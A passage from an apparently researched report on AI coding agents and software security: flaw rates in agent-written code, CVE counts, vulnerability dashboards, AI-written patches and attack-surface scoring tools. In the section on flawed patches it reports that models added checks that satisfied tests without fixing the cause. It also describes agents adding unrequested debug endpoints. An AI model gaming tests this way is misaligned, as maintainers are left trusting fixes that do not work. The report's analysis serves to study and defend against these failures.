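At these rates, a 10,000-line photo site would get about five warnings if an agent wrote it alone and about one if people did. Code that people and agents wrote together had about the same warning rate as code by people alone, and a slightly lower rate after subtracting the warnings they removed. So AI-written lines don't by themselves predict more warnings. The data can't separate two possible explanations. People who share the work may catch the agent's mistakes, and developers may leave an agent alone mostly on quick new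 web projects, where warnings would be common whoever wrote the code.

The overall rate of 0.13 is barely above the rate for people alone, so commits written by agents alone can have supplied at most about 6% of all added lines, even allowing for rounding, although they came from 41% of the sessions. Most of the lines seem to belong to commits credited only to people. Some of those commits must have been huge, and huge commits often consist of data files, copied libraries or generated code. If so, the human rate is low partly because it includes many lines that nobody wrote by hand, and comparing only newly written program code could shrink the 3.8-fold gap a good deal.

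The developers were also unusual in choosing to publish their sessions. The result still matters because it concerns a way of working that is becoming more common. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote practically all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

### Flaws that reviewers remove

Field studies measure the combined effect of agents and the developers who review their code. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of agent-written code ended up in a commit. Developers deleted about 30% of it, and they or the agents rewrote the rest. When an agent wrote all the committed code, the share committed was 65%, either because the code was better or because developers reviewed it less closely.

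Suppose agents put a flaw in 10% of their pull requests and reviewers fix half of those flaws, while people put a flaw in 6% of theirs and reviewers fix a sixth. In both groups, 5% of merged pull requests would then contain a flaw, and a study of merged code would find no difference. If the team stopped reviewing, the rates would be 10% and 6%. Finding equal flaw rates in merged code therefore doesn't show that agents' code is as secure as people's when a team merges it without review. The share of pull requests that people review was already falling at the business-software company described earlier.

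Code review also misses many security weaknesses. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that AI agents wrote to improve security. Many contained security weaknesses themselves, and maintainers often merged these while rejecting others over minor issues. The study didn't compare agents with people, so it can't show whether reviewers catch the same weaknesses more often in human-written code.

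Kraishan's data isn't enough to show how much review contributes either. The review records cover only the agents, and exist for 5% of Codex's pull requests and 51% of Copilot's. Codex may have had few reverts because its code was good, or because its users gave it small, well-defined jobs.

### Who wrote the code?

Comparing AI-written code with human code requires knowing which is which, and much AI-written code has no label. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* used both the author's account and markers in the commit message to identify 850,157 commits involving Claude Code by October 2025. Searching for the account alone found only 3.3% of them. Counting pull requests misses 79% of the projects in which Claude Code left traces in commits, which is why Kraishan had only 459 pull requests from Claude Code, one of the most popular agents. Those 459 may also differ from Claude Code's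 ordinary work, because agents found through pull requests appeared to work mostly on new features, while agents found through commits appeared to do mostly maintenance.

Unlabelled AI code is counted as human code, which makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose 4% of human changes and 8% of AI changes contain a flaw. If AI actually wrote a quarter of the changes credited to people, the apparent human rate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 8% = 5%, and AI changes appear 1.6 times as likely to contain a flaw instead of twice as likely. As more developers use AI without saying so, it becomes harder to find a comparison group written only by people.

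Some researchers study only code that developers openly credit to AI. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT". After dropping 586 files in which the phrase was not in a comment, they had 7,117 files in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Of these, 861 (12.1%) had at least one static-analysis warning that matched a type of flaw in the CWE catalogue. Python files had the highest rates, at 16% for those credited to ChatGPT and 18.5% for those credited to Copilot.

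These figures describe an early period of AI programming, and over 90% of the labelled files came from ChatGPT. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written, but the first warning was typically 43 lines further down, in code that a person may have written. They also had no human-written files for comparison, so 12.1% could be higher or lower than the figure for human code at the time. The developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may include many students and beginners.

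Their ranking of the tools is also doubtful. They report one weakness per 1,739 lines of Copilot's Python and one per 399 lines of ChatGPT's, which makes Copilot look much safer. But their totals reverse the order, with one weakness per 163 lines for Copilot (238 in 38,697 lines) and one per 229 for ChatGPT. They may have averaged over files in some way, but a ranking that depends on the averaging method is a poor basis for choosing a tool.

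Another approach is to guess from the code whether a person or an AI wrote it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, built a detector and applied it to the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025, and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. It labelled 25% to 45% of files as AI-written, depending on the language. It attributed more than three quarters of the vulnerabilities in the sample to people. The flaws attributed to AI were about as severe as the others, but attackers could exploit 86.8% of them over a network, compared with 80.8% of those attributed to people.

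The detector is too inaccurate to support most of this. In a test with equal amounts of AI-written and human code, it flagged 72.2% of the AI-written files, and 71.6% of the files it flagged were AI-written. Given 1,000 files of each kind, it would flag 722 AI-written files and 286 human ones. At that rate, it would label about 29% of files as AI-written in a project that had never used AI, which is more than the lowest rates it found, 25% for Java and 27% for C. It also attributed 60% to 68% of contributions to AI throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year.

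The test was probably too easy. Its human code dated from 2008 to 2010, and its AI-written code came from 11 models that had completed 165 set tasks. A detector could do well partly by telling old code from new, or real projects from exercises. The test also contained no human-written TypeScript, the language with the highest rate, because TypeScript did not exist in 2010.

Random errors in the labels would make AI-written and human flaws look more alike, so the true gap in network exposure could be larger than six points. But errors that vary by programming language could create a gap where none exists. This could happen if the detector mistakes web code for AI's work more often than other code, because flaws in web code are usually easier to reach over a network. The paper's results also conflict. When broken down by language, they show that AI accounted for a larger share of the vulnerabilities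 introduced than of those fixed in every language. When broken down by date, they show that its share of fixes was the larger one throughout 2022 and for most of 2023.

### The same flaw in unrelated projects

If ten people each ask the same model for a photo site, all ten sites might contain the same mistake in nearly identical code. An attacker who found it on one site could try the same attack on the other nine. The clearest known example is the Lovable case described earlier, in which strangers could read data from many sites built with one service. This differs from the copying that Sun and colleagues tested because these sites share a model rather than a codebase.

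Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects, and that AI-introduced flaws last longer and spread further where review is shallow. However, the paper gives no count of repeated templates and no measurements of how long flaws lasted or how closely anyone reviewed the code. It does report that the detector attributed an unusually large share of certain flaws to AI, including about half of one type that involves escaping output. Shared templates could cause this, but so could developers using AI mostly for the kind of code where such flaws occur.

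*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* also found a narrow set of weaknesses in agents' security fixes, including injection flaws, file paths that let an attacker reach the wrong folder, and text-matching rules that an attacker can make extremely slow. People repeat mistakes too, often by copying from the same tutorial. None of these studies measured how often near-identical flawed code appears in unrelated AI-written projects compared with unrelated human ones, so they can't show whether AI makes this repetition worse.

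### Counting CVEs

Published vulnerabilities avoid the problem of false alarms, since somebody has examined each one. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts those that began in AI-written code. The latest count on its page is 78 from May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026, and 43 of them are high or critical severity.

Vibe Security Radar starts with public security advisories. According to its description of its method, it finds the commit that fixed each flaw and uses the affected project's history to trace the faulty lines back to the commit that introduced them. It then checks that commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a credit in the commit message, and uses a language model to assess whether the commit caused the flaw. This method can show that AI-written code led to particular vulnerabilities in real software. For example, one recently listed flaw let a stranger gain administrator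 access to MyTube, a video program.

A count of CVEs traced to AI can't establish whether AI-written code is more or less secure than human code, because it doesn't account for how much code each wrote. Suppose 100 of 1,000 CVEs trace back to AI. If AI wrote 10% of the code, its code has the same rate of CVEs as human code. If AI wrote half, its rate is a ninth of the human rate, and if it wrote 2%, its rate is more than five times the human rate.

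The project scanned 46,831 advisories but could have traced only the 24%, or about 11,200, that came with a fix. The 78 CVEs it traced to AI are 0.17% of all the advisories and 0.7% of those with a fix. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the real number was probably five to ten times higher. Zhao cited OpenClaw, an AI assistant program with more than 300 advisories. It appears to be largely AI-written, but the team could confirm AI's role in only about 20 of its cases because most of the traces were gone.

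Five to ten times 78 would be 390 to 780 vulnerabilities, or roughly 3.5% to 7% of the advisories with a fix. Zhao also said that Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public GitHub commits. AI's share of vulnerabilities could be below, equal to or above its share of commits, depending on how many cases remain hidden. A single project can also greatly affect the count, as OpenClaw accounts for five of the ten recent vulnerabilities listed on the Radar's page.

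AI's share of CVEs also lags behind its share of new code, because flaws can take years to find. Suppose AI suddenly starts writing half of all new code, with the same flaw rate as people. Flaws last two years on average, as in Chromium, and each undiscovered flaw has the same chance of being found every month. After a year, only about a fifth of newly found vulnerabilities will trace back to AI. That share will keep rising towards half for several years, even if the quality of AI's code doesn't change.

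A rise in the count is also hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the Radar found six cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. More AI-written code, more tools that sign their commits and more people looking for flaws could each explain the increase. The search for flaws expanded sharply soon afterwards. In June 2026, 21 organizations reported about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, over 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. The surge began when AI models became good at finding bugs, both in old human code and in new AI-written code.

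A fair comparison would measure vulnerabilities per line in AI-written and human-written code of the same age from the same projects. The result would still depend on what kinds of code the AI and the humans had written, since attackers give more attention to a login page than to a color scheme.

### A tenfold increase in what?

The most alarming field figure comes from *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025), by the security company Apiiro, which reports that development teams using AI produced ten times as many security findings. The article also uses the tenfold figure for the growth in monthly findings from AI-generated code between December 2024 and June 2025, when they passed 10,000. That is a different claim, because it compares two dates rather than teams with and without AI.

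Neither claim gives a rate per line. Apiiro says that developers with AI made three to four times as many commits, so ten times the findings would be about 2.5 to 3.3 times as many per commit. If those commits were also larger, the difference per line would be smaller. The tenfold growth over six months is even less informative, because it could come from a tenfold increase in AI-generated code with no change in the flaw rate.

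Apiiro describes its method in one paragraph. It says it used its own engine to analyze data from tens of thousands of code repositories and several thousand developers at "Fortune 50 enterprises". It does not explain how it identified AI-generated code, how it matched developers who used AI with those who did not, or how many findings were false alarms. SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed* (2025) describes the subject as a single Fortune 20 company with more than 7,000 developers and 62,000 repositories. If that is right, one company's habits and projects could explain much of the result. Apiiro also sells a product for the problem it describes, which gives readers a reason to want the underlying counts.

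In one of its comparisons, developers who used AI exposed certain keys to Microsoft's Azure cloud service nearly twice as often as those who did not. If that is a rate per developer, they exposed fewer keys per commit, because they made three to four times as many commits. That would fit Kraishan's finding that credentials were less common in agents' pull requests. They would still have exposed more keys in total, which matters because an attacker needs only one.

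Other companies' figures have similar problems. *VibeGuard* cites a claim by CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, that AI-generated code has 1.7 times as many issues overall as human code. These issues can include confusing variable names as well as security flaws.

An earlier Apiiro claim bears most directly on the attack surface. *Faster code, greater risks* (Nussbaum, 2025) reported a tenfold increase in programming interfaces that lacked access checks and input validation. An interface like that could let a stranger download every private album on the photo site. The increase would be strong evidence of greater exposure if the total number of interfaces had stayed about the same. If the total had also grown tenfold, the share of unprotected interfaces would be unchanged, although attackers would still have ten times as many unprotected interfaces to try.

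## Can AI also reduce the attack surface?

AI has become very good at finding flaws in existing software, and fixing them makes the software safer. There is much less evidence that AI shrinks the attack surface itself, because a repaired program usually has as many entry points as before.

An agent could protect the photo site in three ways. It could fix the SQL injection in the search box, which removes a flaw but leaves the box open to the same visitors. It could delete an album importer that nobody uses, which removes a way in, along with any undiscovered flaws in the importer. Or it could rewrite the image decoder in a memory-safe language, which is designed to stop programs from reading or writing the wrong parts of memory. That would rule out a whole class of flaw, but the decoder would still open every picture a stranger uploaded.

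Some fixes do reduce exposure, such as adding a missing login check to a page.

### Flaws that people had missed

The case that AI protects software is strongest where companies use it to search their own code. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many as the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release while testing a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

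The 271 figure comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on a program that gave selected organizations early access to that model. In the first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Businesses using a publicly available model, Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic sells these models, but Mozilla's fixes are in a browser that anyone can inspect.

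Gains like these could outweigh the extra flaws that come with more code. In the earlier example, a project that went from introducing five flaws a year to ten eventually had about 20 at any time. If regular AI scans cut the average life of a flaw from two years to six months, that number would fall to 10 × 0.5 = 5. A company with a security team could therefore end up with fewer flaws than before, but a camera club that never scans its site would not.

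### Reports arrive faster than repairs

Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in such projects. These were the totals on November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
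| Reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% on May 22, when the dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). But the number of unpatched reports roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over that period, and at that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived. The real wait should be shorter, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic probably misses some patches.

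A harsher count has circulated more widely. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared this count with the dashboard and found that the 217 include only patched flaws whose ledger status is "fixed". Anthropic counts 629 patches in all, so several hundred of the 4,866 have probably been patched too.

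Garrity also compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings, which makes the repair rate look like 0.6%. Most of those findings had never reached a maintainer, so nobody could have been expected to fix them. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft make in their own products.

Other parts of the criticism are better supported. Anthropic's 94.2% confirmation rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Claude also overrates severity. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

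The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a particularly poor experience. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), they rejected 19 of Anthropic's 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on the other nine. This is one project, but each mistaken report took time its maintainers could have spent on a real flaw.

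Anthropic agrees that checking is the bottleneck. In October 2026 it said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and it has sent thousands of unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them. KIberblick runs a much smaller search and verifies every finding before reporting it. Projects have fixed the problems in 80% of its 120 reports. Those reports covered only 15 projects, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that maintainers act on reports they don't have to check from scratch.

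### Why record CVE totals do not show that new code is worse

VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by early November. GitHub's database of reviewed security advisories shows a similar surge, with 10,492 from 2026 by September 23, compared with about 3,400 to 3,700 in each of the three previous years. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), who report those figures in *Agents on the Patch Path*, found that the growth was broad and did not come from a single project.

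A CVE is counted in the year the flaw was published, even if a programmer introduced it years earlier. Suppose the photo site has had twenty flaws since 2019 and people have reported one a year. If an AI scan finds seven in October 2026, the annual count jumps from one to seven, although the code is no worse and becomes safer once the developer fixes them. Many of the CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard are in programs such as OpenSSL, Wireshark and the Linux kernel, where much of the code predates coding agents.

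The flaws Anthropic found can't explain the surge, since VulnCheck credits the company with only 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total. Many other people also use AI to search for flaws, and AI-written code adds new ones. Separating these causes requires tracing each flaw to the change that introduced it, as Vibe Security Radar tries to do.

The total is also a poor measure of danger, because attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. That share has stayed roughly level, according to VulnCheck figures in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), but if the total doubles at a level share, so does the number that attackers exploit. Attackers have exploited two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. That is fewer than the six or so expected at 1.4%, but many of the 442 are recent and attackers may not have got to them yet. One of the two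 is an SQL injection in the publishing program Ghost that let strangers read its database.

### Agents that write the fixes

If agents could write reliable fixes, the backlog would matter less. For *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched 33,596 pull requests by agents for security terms, checked the matches by hand and found 1,293 whose main purpose was security. They used the same collection as Kraishan, which identifies agents by their own accounts, labels added by agent platforms and markers in the commit data. The table shows how many of the closed pull requests maintainers had merged.

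| Author | Security pull requests merged | Other pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| People | 79.2% | 83.5% |

Maintainers merged agents' security pull requests at a rate 16 percentage points lower than agents' other pull requests, mostly because of which agents wrote them. Maintainers merge Codex's pull requests most often, and Codex wrote 65% of the whole collection but only about 22% of the security pull requests. Comparing each agent's security work with its own other work shrinks the gap to about 4 points on average. The gap also varies with the length of the description. When the description was under 70 words, maintainers merged about 86% of agents' security pull requests and 84% of their others.

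*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* drew on the same collection but used different search terms and had an AI model check the matches. It found that 52.4% of 675 pull requests were merged. That rate looks worse only because it includes pull requests that were still open. Among closed ones, the rate is 62%.

About 15% of the 675 pull requests added at least one static-analysis warning, and merged pull requests did so about as often as rejected ones (14% and 13%). Reviewers therefore don't seem to have screened for the problems behind these warnings. But the study counted only new warnings, not the ones that pull requests removed. A pull request that fixed a serious vulnerability but added a slow text-matching rule would count against the agent.

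Both studies use data from 2025 or earlier. Segal and colleagues looked at more recent fixes by following links from GitHub's advisories to commits. They checked for four signs of AI. A message that credits an agent, or an author name that exactly matches a known agent account, counts as evidence that an agent took part in the commit. A new file of instructions for agents, or new agent settings, shows only that the project was preparing to use one.

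Segal and colleagues removed 29 advisories in which "Devin" was a person, leaving 469, of which 448 credited an agent directly. Advisories with any of the four signs never exceeded 1.1% of a month's total up to November 2025, but made up 6.4% to 9.9% between July and September 2026. The true share is probably higher, because merging often erases the credit and some advisories cite no commit. The flaws were about as severe as those in other advisories. Segal and colleagues did not test whether the fixes worked, and some of the cited commits may be tests or other changes made alongside the fix.

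### Bad fixes and faster attackers

AI-written fixes for hard security problems often fail. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Few patches met that standard. The models often closed some vulnerable paths but left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause.

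Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to do harm than to fix the flaw. That may be true of flaws like these six, but the researchers chose difficult ones, and some of their prompts deliberately gave the model wrong or incomplete information. A missing login check is usually much easier to repair. People also get hard fixes wrong, as the 76 faulty repairs in ImageMagick show. But a partial fix can be worse than none if it leads the developer to close the report.

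Attackers can also use AI to search for flaws. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release for this reason, and warned in May 2026 that other companies would soon have equally capable models. If attackers and defenders both find flaws faster, the outcome depends on how long repairs take.

Suppose defenders have a 90% chance of finding each flaw in the photo site before attackers do. If both sides search ten times as fast, the chance is still 90%. But defenders also need time to repair what they find, say three months. If attackers would take 20 years on average to find a given flaw, they have about a 1% chance of finding it during those three months. If the faster search cuts that average to two years, the chance is about 12%. The overall risk that attackers find the flaw before defenders repair it then rises from 11% to 21%. Cutting the repair time to about nine days would bring the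 risk back to 11%.

The backlog of patches therefore matters more than the number of flaws found. Developers must also get users to install each patch, and publishing it can show attackers where to look. Anthropic advises software makers to shorten their patch cycles and make updates easier to install. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

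### Deleting code instead of repairing it

Deleting code avoids the repair problem because deleted code needs no patch. Suppose the photo site's album importer has 2,000 lines and, on average, one vulnerability. A scan that catches 70% of flaws, followed by perfect repairs, leaves an average of 0.3 vulnerabilities. Deleting the importer leaves none and also removes an entry point. The earlier experiments with PHP applications show how much code can be cut.

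Agents' security pull requests give little sign that agents reduce the attack surface unprompted. Siddiq and colleagues sorted the actions in their 1,293 pull requests into recurring themes, and the most common were restructuring code (957), testing (755) and documentation (692). No theme covers removing features, web addresses or permissions. Some removals could be counted under restructuring or dependency management. But the largest category of security work was adding or extending features such as logins and encryption, so agents seem to make programs safer mainly by adding to them.

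*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* found no clear link between the number of deleted lines and whether maintainers merged a change or how long they took to review it, so reviewers don't appear to be what keeps agents from removing code. A likelier reason agents leave unused code in place is that people ask them to fix or build things, and an unused page causes no error that would lead an agent to it.

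Those pull requests don't show how well agents delete code when a developer asks them to. Agents should be good at parts of the job, such as finding every place that calls the importer, removing the importer and its packages, and running the tests. But the code alone doesn't show whether 40 members still import albums every month, or whether a phone app depends on a web address that nothing else in the project refers to. A developer who wants an agent to prune the site should therefore also give it the server's access logs. Removing permissions is a safer place to start, because permissions are easier to restore than deleted features.

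### Rewriting code in memory-safe languages

Languages such as C let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data. If an attacker's picture makes the photo site's decoder do this, the attacker may be able to take over the server. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of these errors, either by rejecting the code at compile time or by stopping the program when it attempts such a write.

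Memory errors account for about two thirds of the CVEs listed on Anthropic's dashboard. Faithfully rewriting the affected programs in a memory-safe language would have prevented most of these errors, but not the other CVEs, which include login bypasses and forged certificates. The dashboard probably makes memory errors look more common than they are across all software, because many of the listed programs are written in C or C++ and crashes count as candidate flaws. Most websites already use memory-safe languages such as Python and JavaScript. Rewriting them would not fix missing access checks, which Deng and colleagues often found in AI-built applications.

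AI could make rewriting much less work, partly because an agent can check the new program against the old one. It could run both decoders on 100,000 ordinary photos and compare the results. Hostile files are harder to check this way, because the new decoder should handle them differently. The rewrite could also lose a safeguard that somebody added after an old attack. Rust does not rule out memory errors completely, since programmers can switch off some of its checks. One of the errors on Anthropic's dashboard is in Firecracker, which Amazon wrote mostly in Rust to isolate cloud workloads.

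A rewrite removes some flaws and adds others, so it helps only if it removes more than it adds. If the decoder has ten flaws and a rewrite removes the seven that are memory errors, three remain. Adding two new flaws would bring the total to five, and adding eight would bring it to eleven. Rewriting is likely to help most with code that handles strangers' files in an unsafe language, so the photo site's developer would do well to start with the decoder and leave tools that only the developer can run for later.

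## How could attack-surface measurement decide whether AI-written code is ready to deploy?

Comparing a program's attack surface before and after a change can reveal an open port or a public page that nobody asked for. It can't show whether the code behind that page is sound, so a low attack-surface score is never enough reason to deploy. A team could make this comparison for every change before merging it. A company choosing a coding agent, or a lab preparing to release one, could test the agent on many tasks and measure how much attack surface it tends to add.

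Free tools can already list the ports, web addresses and permissions that a change adds. OWASP's draft guidance tells code reviewers to check whether a change opens new ports or accepts new inputs. If it does, they should look for a design that avoids this or, if there is none, make sure the business knows about the added risk. Blocking a merge because a weighted attack-surface score went up and choosing between agents by the exposure they add are still proposals.

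### A scoring tool at SAP

The business-software company SAP took part in an early trial of a score that developers could check as they worked. *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, by Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, describes an add-on for Eclipse, a program for writing Java. The tool maps function calls, starting from the functions that other software can call, then marks every function that exchanges data with another system or uses Java's standard input and output functions.

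All the code in the SAP service ran with the same privileges, so the researchers couldn't use privileges to tell a dangerous function from a harmless one. They used the source of the data instead. SAP had already rated the severity of possible attacks on the service. The ratings averaged 5 for attacks that used a function's direct inputs, 3 for stored data and 1 for data from another system. The researchers turned these ratings into weights of 35, 18 and 1. For access effort, they gave public functions a 1 and internal ones, which only SAP's own components could call, an 18.

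A function with two inputs that also calls three functions in another system has a damage potential of 2 × 35 + 3 × 1 = 73. It scores 73 if it is public and about 4 if it is internal. The researchers measured three successive versions of the service:

| Version | Public entry and exit points | Internal entry and exit points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 0 | 4,649.00 |
| 2 | 67 | 0 | 4,687.00 |
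| 3 | 71 | 4 | 5,298.44 |

The number of public points rose by four each time, but the score rose by 38 and then by 611. Counting only public points would have made the two updates seem to have about the same effect. In version 3, the developers also made one public interface internal, which lowered the score, but new features raised it by more.

The tool shows how much each function contributes to the attack surface, so a developer can add a feature, check the new score and try another design. Manadhata and colleagues also suggest using it to check that a security patch doesn't enlarge the attack surface. They set no score above which SAP should refuse to release a version, and they left testing the measurements' validity for SAP's applications to later work. The tool missed indirect entry points. On large programs, it had to use a rougher map of function calls, which overstated the attack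 surface. A team that blocked changes based on those scores would have had some false alarms.

### What current tools compare

Today's tools mostly list changes in the attack surface and leave users to judge how much each one matters. Microsoft's *Attack Surface Analyzer* records a computer's settings before and after someone installs a program, then reports changes such as new open ports, user accounts, background services or firewall rules. Microsoft says in *Attack Surface Analyzer 2.0* (2024) that its own product groups use the tool. It is better suited to checking a finished version than every pull request, because a fair comparison requires installing the program on a clean machine.

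OWASP Noir reads source code to find endpoints (web addresses that accept requests). Its diff mode compares two versions of a project and lists the endpoints that the new version adds, removes or changes (OWASP Noir, *Comparing Code with Diff Mode*). Users can pass Noir's list to ZAP, a program that tests running web applications (ZAP, 2024). This helps because a scanner that only follows links would miss a debug page that no other page links to.

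Another tool, oasdiff, compares two specifications, which are files describing a service's endpoints and the data they accept. Nordic APIs' *Using oasdiff to Detect Breaking Changes in APIs* explains that it is meant to warn developers about changes that would break other people's programs. Projects can run it on every pull request that changes the specification, as in GitHub's *Add oasdiff breaking change detection*. A new endpoint doesn't normally break anyone's program, so a team looking for exposure would need the full list of differences, not just the breaking ones. Even the full list won't show a debug page that an agent leaves out of the specification.

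Package lists are easy to compare because most projects already keep one in a file, but seeing what each package can do is harder. For programs written in Go, Google's *Capslock* (2023) traces which privileged operations, or capabilities, a package can reach, either directly or through other packages. McClintock and Dethridge, in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*, report that fewer than 2% of package updates add a capability. A check for new capabilities would therefore flag few enough updates for a person to examine.

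git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) turns Capslock's report into an automatic check. It saves a list of a project's capabilities and fails the build if a later version has a new one. Its documentation gives an example that could come from the photo site: the code that handles uploads calls an image-resizing package, which can start other programs on the server. A package list would show only that the site resizes images.

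| Tool | A change to the photo site that it could reveal | A change that it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Surface Analyzer | A database port left open after installation | A debug page on the port the site already uses |
| OWASP Noir | A debug page in the source code | An image package that can now start other programs |
| oasdiff | An extra endpoint in the specification | An endpoint that the specification leaves out |
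| capcheck | An image package that can now start other programs | A new page that uses a capability its package already had |

The documentation for capcheck suggests configuring it to ignore changes in file and network access for most projects, because reporting them would cause too many alerts. A project that follows this advice won't get an alert when its code first gains the ability to open a network connection.

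Counting endpoints won't reveal that an agent has removed the login check from an existing one. A team can detect the removal by sending each endpoint the same requests as a logged-out visitor, a member and an administrator, before and after the change, and comparing the responses. This test may be more useful than a longer list of endpoints, given how often Deng and colleagues found missing access checks in AI-built applications.

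### A service with eight endpoints

Suppose a small service has eight endpoints, all running with ordinary privileges, which have a weight of 3. Six require a login, which has an access effort of 3. The other two are open to everyone, with an effort of 1. Dividing each endpoint's privilege weight by its access effort and adding the results gives a score of 6 × 3/3 + 2 × 3/1 = 12.

The developer asks an agent for a page where members can download their own data. This requires one more endpoint, which sits behind the login and runs with ordinary privileges, so it adds 3/3 = 1 and brings the score to 13. But the agent also creates a debug endpoint that the developer didn't request, and leaves it in the finished code. That endpoint is public and runs with full control of the server, so it adds 5/1 = 5 and brings the score to 18.

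The weights are a matter of judgment, so the table repeats the sum with others.

| Weights | Before | With the requested endpoint | With the debug endpoint as well | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 12 | 13 | 18 | 50% |
| Full control counts the same as ordinary privileges (3) | 12 | 13 | 16 | 33% |
| A login takes half as much effort (1.5) | 18 | 20 | 25 | 39% |
| Anyone can register, so a login adds no effort (1) | 24 | 27 | 32 | 33% |
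| Full control is much worse (20) and a login is a strong barrier (18) | 7 | 7.2 | 27.2 | 288% |

The debug endpoint adds more to the score than the requested one in every row. It will always add at least as much if the weights treat full control as at least as dangerous as ordinary privileges, and a login as at least as much effort as no login. A limit on how much a change can raise the total score is less reliable. With a 35% limit, a team would block this change under three of the five sets of weights and allow it under the other two.

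Changing the weights can also change which design scores better. Suppose the developer could build the download page either with ordinary privileges and no login, for a score of 3/1 = 3, or with full control behind a login, for a score of 5/3 = 1.7. Under the original weights, the version with full control is better because its score is lower. But if anyone can register, that version scores 5/1 = 5, while the ordinary one still scores 3. When two designs trade privilege against access, the developer has to consider who could realistically get an account.

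Suppose the agent leaves out the debug endpoint but makes the download endpoint vulnerable to SQL injection. The score is 13, the same as if the download endpoint were secure. The risk formula described earlier would distinguish the two versions. If every endpoint has a 2% chance of an exploitable flaw, the total is 13 × 0.02 = 0.26. If the download endpoint is certain to be exploitable and the other 12 stay at 2%, the total is 12 × 0.02 + 1 = 1.24, almost five times as high.

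The probabilities are hard to find. *A Clairvoyant Approach to Evaluating Software (In)Security* (Jain, Tsai and Porter, 2017) proposes training a model on past CVEs and many properties of code, then using it during development to predict whether a change makes a program more or less prone to vulnerabilities. The proposed model uses many properties partly because size alone explained only about a quarter of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities across 164 open-source programs, even on a scale that compressed large differences. But a model trained on human-written code may misjudge an agent's code, so attacking the new endpoint directly gives better evidence.

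### Separating required from unrequested exposure

The simplest objection to using the score as a gate is that useful features need attack surface. An agent that adds nothing gets the best score, and one that deletes the whole service gets zero. Jain and colleagues make the same complaint about counting lines of code. A check that compares the new exposure with what the task needed avoids most of this problem:

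1. Before the agent starts, the person requesting the change writes down the exposure it should need.
2. A build server compares the old and new versions using tools and settings that the agent cannot edit.
3. The server subtracts the expected exposure and flags whatever is left.
4. A reviewer has the agent remove each flagged item, or approves it and records the reason.
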